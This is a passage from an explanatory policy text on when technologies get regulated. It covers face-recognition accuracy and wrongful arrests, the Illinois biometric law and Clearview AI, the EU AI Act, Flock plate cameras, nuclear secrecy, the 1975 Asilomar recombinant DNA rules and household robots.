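Detectives often search a gallery of photographs without setting a minimum similarity score. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests this software, classes such searches as "investigation". The software ranks the most similar faces, so the detective gets a list of names even if the culprit is not in the gallery. Galleries can include driving-licence photographs as well as mugshots. EFF warned in 2020 that police had access to hundreds of millions of images of law-abiding Americans, many of whom had been photographed only for a licence.

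The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly reports as a match. A stricter cutoff lowers this rate but makes the software miss more true matches. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default cutoff of 80 per cent and that police should use 99 per cent. The ACLU answered that a police department might leave the default in place too.

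Suppose police scan 100,000 people passing through a station, ten of whom are on a wanted list, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000 to somebody on the list. It will wrongly flag about 100 innocent people. Even if it also spots all ten wanted people, about 100 of its 110 alerts, or 91 per cent, will be wrong. An officer told that the software is 99.9 per cent accurate could easily assume that most alerts are right.

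The size of the gallery matters too. If the false-match rate for one comparison is *f* and the gallery holds *N* people, the chance of at least one false match is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With a rate of one in a million and a gallery of a million, that comes to 63 per cent. (Some software does not search by making separate comparisons, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

Police tried something like the station example as early as January 2001, when they scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida. The ACLU wrote to the mayor four days later to object. Tampa later installed face-recognition cameras in a nightlife district, but gave up on them in 2003 after they had led to no arrests. The software was then too poor to be much of a threat, which may be why so few legislators acted on the ACLU's warning.

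### The government's accuracy tests

In December 2019 NIST published NISTIR 8280, the report on demographics in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* series. NIST had tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False-match rates commonly differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had more false matches than men. Some software from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs was partly responsible. A few of the most accurate gallery-search systems showed hardly any difference between groups.

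Accuracy has improved a lot since. The Federation of American Scientists reports these results for the best systems:

| Task | False matches allowed by the cutoff | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two good front-facing photographs (January 2025) | 1 in 33,000 comparisons | About 1 in 800 |
| Find a mugshot in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots (early 2025) | 1 in 300 searches | About 1 in 2,000 |
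| Compare two mugshots (March 2026) | 1 in 1,000,000 comparisons | 1 in 500 |

These are good photographs of people facing the camera. When engineers gave a leading system pictures from a kiosk to match against visa photographs, it missed about one person in 30. Images from security cameras are often much worse, and nobody has a large, labelled collection of them to test with.

The demographic gaps persist. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, with a table dated March 2025, compares pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. In the Federation's analysis, the ten best systems produced on average 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. The top system wrongly matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons and West African women over 65 about once in 50. Estimates for small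 groups are noisy, and mislabelled visa photographs can look like false matches. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice was closer to a factor of 1.5.

If the true gap were anywhere near 23-fold, a small group could account for most of the false alerts at the station. Suppose a tenth of the 100,000 passers-by belong to a group with 23 times the false-match rate of the rest. That group of 10,000 would trigger about 230 false alerts, and the other 90,000 people would trigger about 90.

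Companies use NIST's rankings to sell their products. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), for example, announced in August that it had achieved top performance in NIST's latest gallery-search results. But companies choose whether to submit their products for testing, so a police department can buy software that NIST has never tested.

### Arrests, right and wrong

Police have evidence that face recognition helps them. The Federation reports that New York's police made 2,878 arrests from it in the first five years, and London's Metropolitan Police made 100 with cameras mounted in the street, including that of a kidnapping suspect. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. These examples count against the SHARE Foundation's *Beyond the Face* (2024), a book by campaigners who did not find "a single example" of biometric mass surveillance keeping people safe. But the New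 York and London figures count arrests rather than convictions, and nobody knows how many of all these cases officers would have solved anyway.

By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. More recently, a white grandmother in Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

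Nine is a small number compared with thousands of arrests, but it is a minimum, because defendants often do not learn that police used the software and some innocent people plead guilty.

In most of these cases a simple check would have exposed the mistake. The usual proposal is to have a person review each match, but the Federation doubts this is enough, because software is often better than people at comparing faces and tends to fail on the hardest pictures. Requiring other evidence before an arrest is more useful. Detroit's police adopted such a rule in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested in 2020. They may no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a witness picking the same person from a set of photographs.

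Shops have made similar mistakes. Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, and its staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using the technology for five years.

### The Illinois law and Clearview AI

Illinois had a strong law well before any of these arrests. Pay By Touch let shoppers in the state pay with a fingerprint, and when it went bankrupt in 2007, people worried about who might buy the prints. The legislature passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before phones or social networks recognised faces. Under the act, a company must get written consent before it collects a fingerprint or face scan, and it may not sell the data. Anyone whose data a company takes unlawfully can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation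 was reckless or intentional.

Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue for liquidated damages, which the HEW committee had wanted in 1973 and Congress left out of the Privacy Act. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could claim these damages without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case about its photo-tagging tool. Texas passed a comparable law in 2009 but let only its attorney general sue, and none did until 2022. Individuals' right to sue seems to have mattered more than the wording of the rule.

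In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that Clearview AI, a small company, had copied about three billion photographs from websites and was selling face searches to hundreds of police agencies. The ACLU sued under Illinois's early biometric privacy law, and the settlement of May 2022 restricted Clearview nationwide. The company agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies and individuals, and to sell to nobody in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

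It did not close Clearview or end its main business. The Illinois law exempts state and local government, and police elsewhere could keep buying Clearview's service. The company now claims to hold more than 70 billion images. It could not afford large damages in a separate class action, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the people in its database a 23 per cent stake in the company. Attorneys general from more than 20 states had objected to the settlement, which gives the victims a financial interest in Clearview's success.

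The law was also costly for businesses that were nothing like Clearview. Employees sued over fingerprint time clocks, and a 2023 ruling that every scan was a separate violation exposed the hamburger chain White Castle to a possible $17 billion in damages. In 2024 the legislature limited damages to one award per person.

### The European prohibitions

The European Union acted much later, when face recognition was already in wide use, but it covered the police. Since 2 February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited anyone from building a face-recognition database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the Internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its gallery. The Act also bans software that infers people's race, religion or politics from their bodies, and, with medical and safety exceptions, software that infers emotions at work or school. Police may not use live face recognition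 in public places, with three exceptions:

- Searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
- Preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- Finding a suspect in a listed crime, such as murder or drug trafficking, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

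| | Illinois, 2008 | European Union, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Private companies, except many banks | Police and companies, depending on the prohibition |
| Main rule | No collection without written consent | No live police searches in public, and no indiscriminate copying of faces |
| Main gap | Government use | Searches of recorded footage, and national security |
| Who enforces it | The people affected, in court | Regulators, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |

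The exception for recorded footage is large. Police can film a demonstration and compare the faces with a database that evening, under looser conditions than for a live search. In March 2025, weeks after the prohibitions took effect, Hungary changed its law so that police could use face recognition on people at a banned Pride march. Lawyers disagreed about whether that counted as a live search. The Act doesn't generally ban AI lie detectors either. It classes their use by police and border officers as high-risk, so officers can use them under supervision.

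### From stolen cars to searchable journeys

A number-plate camera photographs each passing vehicle, reads its plate and checks it against a list of stolen or wanted cars. This check does not require keeping a record of everyone else. New Hampshire makes police delete a plate within three minutes unless it matches the list. Most states let police keep the records much longer, and those records show where a driver has been.

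Oklahoma is a case of function creep. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Surveillance Cameras and Warrantless Searches* describes a 2016 law that allowed the use of plate cameras to find uninsured drivers. According to the Oklahoma Constitution's *Impact of License Plate Readers on Privacy Studied*, Representative Gann says that the law greatly reduced the number of uninsured drivers, but that officials now use the data "well beyond what the law allows".

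Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, made the same change on a national scale by linking the cameras of thousands of towns. ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026) cites a volunteer count of more than 135,000 plate cameras in the country, four-fifths of them Flock's. Besides reading plates, the software lets police search for cars by bumper sticker or roof rack, as Schneier noted in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*. The ACLU found a "Convoy Search" for vehicles that often travel together, which can reveal a driver's friends. Tech Policy Press' *Unless Flock Is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow Even More* describes a further step, in which police search stored video by typing a description.

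In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death, but records EFF published that October showed deputies had opened a "death investigation" and discussed charging her. In Kentucky, authorities accused an officer of using Flock to track his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. According to headlines collected by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, at least 20 Georgia officials had been arrested for misusing the system by July 2026. Immigration officers also gained informal access to some networks despite state laws against it, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*.

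Plate readers make mistakes as well. An NYU Law brief in a federal appeal (2026) cites a Colorado case in which police handcuffed Black girls and held them at gunpoint because their family's car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from another state. The family received $1.9 million. In one California city, news reports put the error rate at 71 per cent. If that is the share of alerts that were wrong, the cameras could still have read nearly every plate correctly, because stolen cars are rare in traffic, just as wanted people are rare in a station.

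The main argument for the cameras is that they help solve crimes. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) mentions studies suggesting that they can reduce car theft and examples of other crimes they helped to solve. To catch a stolen car, police mostly need an instant alert, which New Hampshire's rule allows. The stronger argument for keeping stored records is that police need them to trace a murderer's car after the crime.

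### Courts and councils in 2026

These cameras were installed openly, and the ACLU warned about stored plate records in 2013. Legislatures could have set limits then, and any city council could have done so when it signed a contract. But councils were buying a tool against local crime, and most drivers in the shared database lived elsewhere.

Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to search number-plate camera records. Judges have long held that drivers cannot expect privacy for a plate that anyone on the road can read. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld the use of 176 cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. Ban the Cams' *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city* (2026) reports that the judge found the network too sparse to track people the way phone records do. Yet the cameras had recorded Lee Schmidt, one of the residents who sued, 526 times in less than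 five months. He and the Institute for Justice appealed.

On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled in Chatrie v. United States that police carry out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain people's location history from Google. Brown and Canon (2026) think the decision puts Kentucky's new plate-camera law in doubt (*The Supreme Court has a message for Kentucky on surveillance*). Flock Safety replies in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* that Google's records followed phones continuously, even inside homes, and that the Court never mentioned plate readers. Both points are fair, but the Court also worried that police could reconstruct anyone's past movements "at the click of a button", as WV MetroNews notes in *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026). A dense enough network of plate cameras would let them do much the same.

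Judge Sara Hill of Oklahoma took that view in October. A deputy had searched for a car, apparently only because it had a California plate, and received a month of data with more than 50 sightings in several states. Hill called this "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and threw out the evidence. In November Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama rejected her reasoning, as Sanders reported in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (2026). Lewis wrote that each camera gives only a snapshot, and that a court may not speculate about what Flock will be able to do later. Frank's *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants For Flock Camera* (2026) reports that an Ohio court also found that police need no warrant. Tokson sees the law turning against warrantless searches, while Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) considers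 the challengers unlikely to win. Under Lewis's approach, police will already depend on a network by the time it is dense enough to concern a court.

City councils moved faster. Los Angeles police dropped Flock in July, amid concern about immigration officials' access. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) counts more than 55 such decisions in a year. Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted eight to nil in August to stop using the cameras. A campaign group cited in TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) counted 90 cities and counties that ended contracts that month, and 214 since 2021. Tokson's figure in November was "more than 80", so the counts must use different definitions. Even 214 is a small fraction of the 5,000 or more communities with Flock cameras.

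Flock responded in August by reducing its default storage time from 30 days to seven. Under that setting, the Oklahoma deputy would have seen about a week of the driver's movements instead of a month. In early December the company said it would cut 28 per cent of its staff, according to *Surveillance Daily* (2026), a digest published by the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

Ending a contract does not always end the surveillance promptly. In Plymouth, Minnesota, four police cars boxed in the motoring journalist Joel Feder after a false alert, and the council voted in September to cancel its contract with Flock. Feder reported in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (2026) that the cameras were still up a month later, although the police chief had unplugged them himself.

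But these contracts expire, which gives opponents of the cameras the same advantage as a sunset clause. Columbus, Ohio, will let its contract lapse on 25 December 2026 after a year of misuse allegations, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026). Its residents will still pass cameras when they drive through towns that have kept them.

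## Nuclear technology and recombinant DNA: rules set early

Cookies and license plate cameras were in use for years before anyone restricted them, but two of the twentieth century's most worrying technologies had rules almost from the start. The US Army put research on nuclear weapons under strict secrecy three years before the first bomb fell. In 1974, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. They did so about two years after the first splicing, when nobody had been hurt.

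### Szilard's plan and the Atomic Energy Act

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atom such as uranium. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more atoms. If every split causes two more, about 80 doublings will split a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second. Physicists could calculate the danger years before anyone could build an atomic bomb.

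Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, asked his colleagues in the spring of 1939 to stop publishing on fission. Some refused. As Aidinoff and Kaiser recount, he then suggested that journals record when each article arrived, so that scientists got credit for being first, but hold it back until publication was safe. This removed a scientist's main selfish reason to publish, but the plan relied on voluntary cooperation between rivals in several countries on the eve of a war. During 1939, scientists in at least five countries raised the idea of a fission weapon with their governments. When articles on fission grew scarce in the leading American physics journal, Igor Kurchatov in the Soviet Union thought this confirmed his suspicions and pressed his government harder.

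Szilard foresaw the danger but had no power over anyone. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, from June 1942. It had power over the project's workers and tried to tell each one only what the job required. Congress kept much of this system after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 handed the work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, gave the government a monopoly on the materials that can fuel a bomb, and made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret". Normally an official has to decide to classify a document, but under the Act a physicist's new idea about weapons was secret from the start and stayed secret until the commission released it.

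These controls did harm too. Private companies could not develop nuclear power until Congress amended the Act in 1954. British scientists had helped build the wartime bomb, but the Act cut Britain off from the results, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. Officials also used secrecy against critics. The Federation of Atomic Scientists had campaigned successfully for civilian control. Soon afterward, the FBI and the House Un-American Activities Committee began accusing its members of Communist sympathies. Scientists often struggled to answer such charges because officials would not show their lawyers the classified evidence. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime weapons laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1954.

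Secrecy also failed to preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Aidinoff and Kaiser suggest that excessive secrecy may even have sped up the arms race. That is hard to establish, since the Soviet government would surely have wanted a bomb anyway, and the spies' success shows that secrecy failed, not that it made the race faster. Aidinoff and Kaiser accept that some secrecy was justified, and few people at the time wanted to publish bomb designs. They have better support for their complaint that the system grew until it blocked legitimate research and political debate.

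### From failed control to inspections

In June 1946 the United States proposed at the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first, the Americans would not give theirs up until controls were working, and the talks failed. Trust was already poor because a defector had revealed in February that the Soviets had spied on the wartime bomb project.

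International inspections came later. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study that compares nuclear and genetic technology with AI, traces them to the Atoms for Peace initiative of 1953 and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. Under the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency check. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. If a country has declared 100 kilograms at a plant and the inspectors find 92, it has to explain the difference.

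The results are mixed but better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. But Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of the technology, and North Korea built a bomb despite the treaty. The treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the five countries that had tested bombs by then kept them. The secrecy came early, but the inspections, which probably did more to limit the spread of weapons, were added later.

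### The pause of 1974

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called Paul Berg of Stanford about a planned experiment. Berg wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and Pollack feared it might cause cancer in people. Berg dismissed the worry at first but dropped the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

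By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance, and the gene worked. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. He met a small group at MIT the following spring. One of them, David Baltimore, recalled that the scenarios they "could write down on paper were frightening enough".

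In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new genes for toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. *E. coli* can swap genes with other bacteria, some of them harmful, so a dangerous gene might spread beyond the laboratory. The eleven signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to draw up guidelines.

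Berg asked biologists to stop work, and every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Szilard had failed with a smaller request, that physicists withhold their results. But Berg's group led the field, was giving up its own experiments, and asked for a short delay in peacetime. NIH could also withhold money from anyone who ignored the pause.

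### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people, nearly all of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, told NPR that the participants were mostly excited about the work ahead. The lawyers added a selfish reason for caution to the public-spirited one by warning the scientists that if they did not restrain themselves, less sympathetic outsiders would (Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025)).

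In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed grading experiments by risk and matching containment to the estimated danger. They admitted that the first estimates would be partly intuitive, and wanted standards to start strict and change as people learned more.

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
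| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Access for staff only, no sucking liquids up by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Putting mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or burned exhaust air, bacteria tested for inability to spread |
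| Too dangerous for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | No experiments |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the plan. Scientists could breed a strain that grew well in a flask but died almost anywhere else. Because this safeguard was part of the organism, it remained in place if the bacteria escaped, so a spill or a careless worker mattered much less.

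On 23 June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that built on the Asilomar scheme but replaced its recommendations with stricter conditions (NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*). They ranked rooms and procedures from P1 to P4 and biological barriers from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

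Researchers needed both kinds of barrier because even a tiny survival rate could leave many live bacteria. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so if someone poured it down a sink and one in 100 million survived, about 10,000 would remain. Volume mattered because a larger culture would leave more survivors, and the scientists at Asilomar had put off experiments with more than ten litres if the bacteria could make something harmful.

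Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, insisted on a public hearing before approving the guidelines, to the dismay of scientists who thought they had finished. He then issued them before completing an environmental review because, as he explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the voluntary agreement was weakening. The guidelines bound only laboratories that received NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own research, but private companies could choose whether to comply.

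### The Cambridge hearings

On the evening NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. Harvard had announced a public meeting about the project in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned more from the *Boston Phoenix*, a local weekly. He enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Because most people at the hearing were not scientists, he told the university's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations (MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976)).

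The critics in Cambridge included biologists. Several Harvard professors opposed the laboratory, and the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People warned that the lab's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat recombinant DNA as a matter of local public health. Massachusetts cities had long held power over health hazards within their borders, regardless of who funded the work.

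On 7 July the council voted five to four for a three-month pause on P3 and P4 experiments, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports, and appointed a board of residents to study the matter. Its members included clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council agreed, nine to nil, on 7 February 1977. Vellucci voted for the rules after his proposal for a complete ban failed.

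The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to everyone in the city, including private companies. It required EK2 bacteria for all P3 work and told institutions to try to monitor whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. It banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 and EK2. A new city committee could inspect laboratories, and violations could bring a fine of $200 a day and closure.

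The ordinance slowed some research. Baltimore complained that it forbade work NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow lab space elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who helped found the biotechnology company Biogen, did important cloning experiments at a British biological-warfare laboratory because he feared delays at home.

Yet Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists credit the hearing. That is probably too much credit, since Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and California's industry grew quickly under looser rules. But Scheffler has evidence from company files that settled rules helped. When Biogen was looking for a site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge because "the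 battle [...] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. The company also helped the city revive the ordinance, which the council had accidentally repealed in 1978. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up after facing 200 worried residents.

### How the rules were relaxed

According to Fredrickson, the federal guidelines needed revision within six months. The drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. But NIH had included no procedure for changing the guidelines, so it took two and a half years to issue a new version. Carvão and colleagues warn that early rules can lock in early assumptions, and this case is a good example.

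The revised guidelines of January 1979 exempted many harmless experiments and included a procedure for changing the remaining rules, or abolishing them when they were no longer needed. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that NIH lowered containment in January 1980 for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used, and exempted work with that strain in July 1981. That year Baltimore and another biologist, Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that remained compulsory for NIH-funded institutions (Johnson 1982).

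Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed. Fredrickson was relieved, because he thought an honourable beginning had been followed by "dangerous overreaction". The risk turned out to be low, but that does not show that the pause was foolish, because nobody had the evidence in 1974 and a strict rule that officials can loosen is easier to live with than a weak one they cannot tighten.

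### What Asilomar left out

Science for the People sent the Asilomar meeting an open letter demanding public participation. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, said most people there read it and threw it away. No member of the group attended. One member, Jonathan King, thought being the only left-winger among 150 scientists would have been a trap.

Baltimore said at the opening that the meeting would not deal with biological warfare, though he called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for it. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against engineered organisms for military use, but the organisers left this out. The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to develop such weapons, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it (Cobb (2025), *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). The Biological Weapons Convention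 took effect a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet government broke it. A statement from Asilomar would hardly have stopped a government willing to break a treaty, but grading experiments by the risk of an accident could not prevent deliberate harm either.

Participants also didn't discuss money. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in 1974, and Berg was horrified to find out a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb thinks that if the news had become public, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich.

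About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, this time including social scientists, activists, artists and Indigenous representatives. Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise the event, described three competing ways of remembering the 1975 meeting: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elite's attempt to avoid outside regulation (Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Each has some basis, since the scientists did stop work, overestimate the risk and hope to keep Congress away.

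Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, takes the third view furthest, arguing that scientists secured their independence for a while but eventually bred distrust. The hearings in Somerville offer some support. In 1981 an alderman there asked how residents were supposed to feel about a technology that had frightened the experts five years earlier. Residents had no part in that first judgment of the danger, so they had no particular reason to believe the same experts when they decided the technology was safe.

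The participants in 2025 produced 27 statements called "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of those present. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts them with the original agreement, in which scientists promised to restrain themselves and so gave NIH a commitment it could turn into rules. The entreaties mostly ask other people to act, so they bind nobody. The criticism is fair, though the first meeting had one technique to discuss and the second covered topics from weapons to conservation. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that so few people did such work in 1975 that it could be kept more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he doubts that a meeting like the first could happen again.

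Some researchers are trying to act early anyway. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota belongs to a group that has called for a moratorium on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Immune systems might not recognise such organisms, which nobody has made yet. Cobb left the meeting convinced that people should debate a technology before it is commercialised.

### Which of these conditions computing had

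Four conditions made early rules possible in these cases, and the early computer network shared more of them than its later history suggests.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons, 1940s | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | ARPANET, mid-1970s | Web advertising, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories or sites | Yes | Yes | Yes, a few dozen | No |
| Dependence on public money | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Physical material to contain | Uranium and plutonium | Bacteria | No | No |
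| Danger that experts could describe | Yes | Yes, though they overestimated it | Yes, for wiretapping | Yes, for tracking by cookies |

ARPA paid for its network and chose who could join, so it had much the same leverage as NIH. Willis Ware had described the danger of interception in 1967. The only condition missing was a physical material to track. An inspector can weigh uranium and notice that some is gone, but copying a message leaves the original in place. That makes rules about interception harder to enforce, but it would not have stopped ARPA from requiring encryption in its contracts once public-key methods existed.

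Two other differences probably mattered more. If Berg's experiment had gone wrong, his own staff might have been the first to fall ill. The network's designers had much less to fear from eavesdropping, which would mostly hurt people who had not yet joined. The government's experts also had different interests. NIH had no reason to want bacteria to escape, whereas the NSA, which knew most about encryption, wanted to keep it out of public hands.

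Public money gave the authorities leverage only while the work relied on it. In the Boston area, commercial work soon accounted for at least 95 per cent of recombinant DNA use, and none of it depended on NIH grants. The Internet also moved away from public funding in 1995, when the National Science Foundation, which had run its main American network after the ARPANET, handed that role to private companies.

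The Privacy Act of 1974 was computing's closest equivalent to the NIH guidelines. Both came early, and both left out private companies. In biotechnology, local governments regulated some of the companies that the guidelines left out. Cambridge, for example, had rules for private companies before Biogen built its laboratory there. But when DoubleClick began tracking people across the web, no general American privacy law applied to it.

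## Connected robots in homes and public places

Companies sell roughly 20 million robot vacuums a year, many with cameras, so new safeguards for them will mostly be retrofits. Humanoid robots, which have arms and are meant to do many different jobs, are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Rules for humanoids could therefore still come early, as they did for recombinant DNA.

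Researchers foresaw the misuse by 2009. That year, Tamara Denning and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three household robots then on sale and found that an attacker could intercept login details and view the video from a robot's camera.

### What Calo took from Internet law

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, defines a robot as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the result. He names three qualities that set robots apart from the Internet.

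The first is embodiment, which means that a robot's software can physically hurt someone. American courts at first treated most losses from faulty software as purely economic and limited what customers could claim. In 1996 Congress also protected websites from liability for much of what their users post. Calo expected lawmakers to find it hard to give robot makers similar protection once robots started injuring people.

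The second quality Calo describes is emergence, or useful behaviour that nobody programmed in detail. Two robots that look identical can act very differently because of small differences in their software, so nobody can tell what a robot will do by looking at it. The third is social valence, people's tendency to treat robots as if they were alive. Calo notes that soldiers have sometimes put themselves in danger to save military robots. Somebody who thinks of a household robot as a companion may forget that a company can receive what the robot records.

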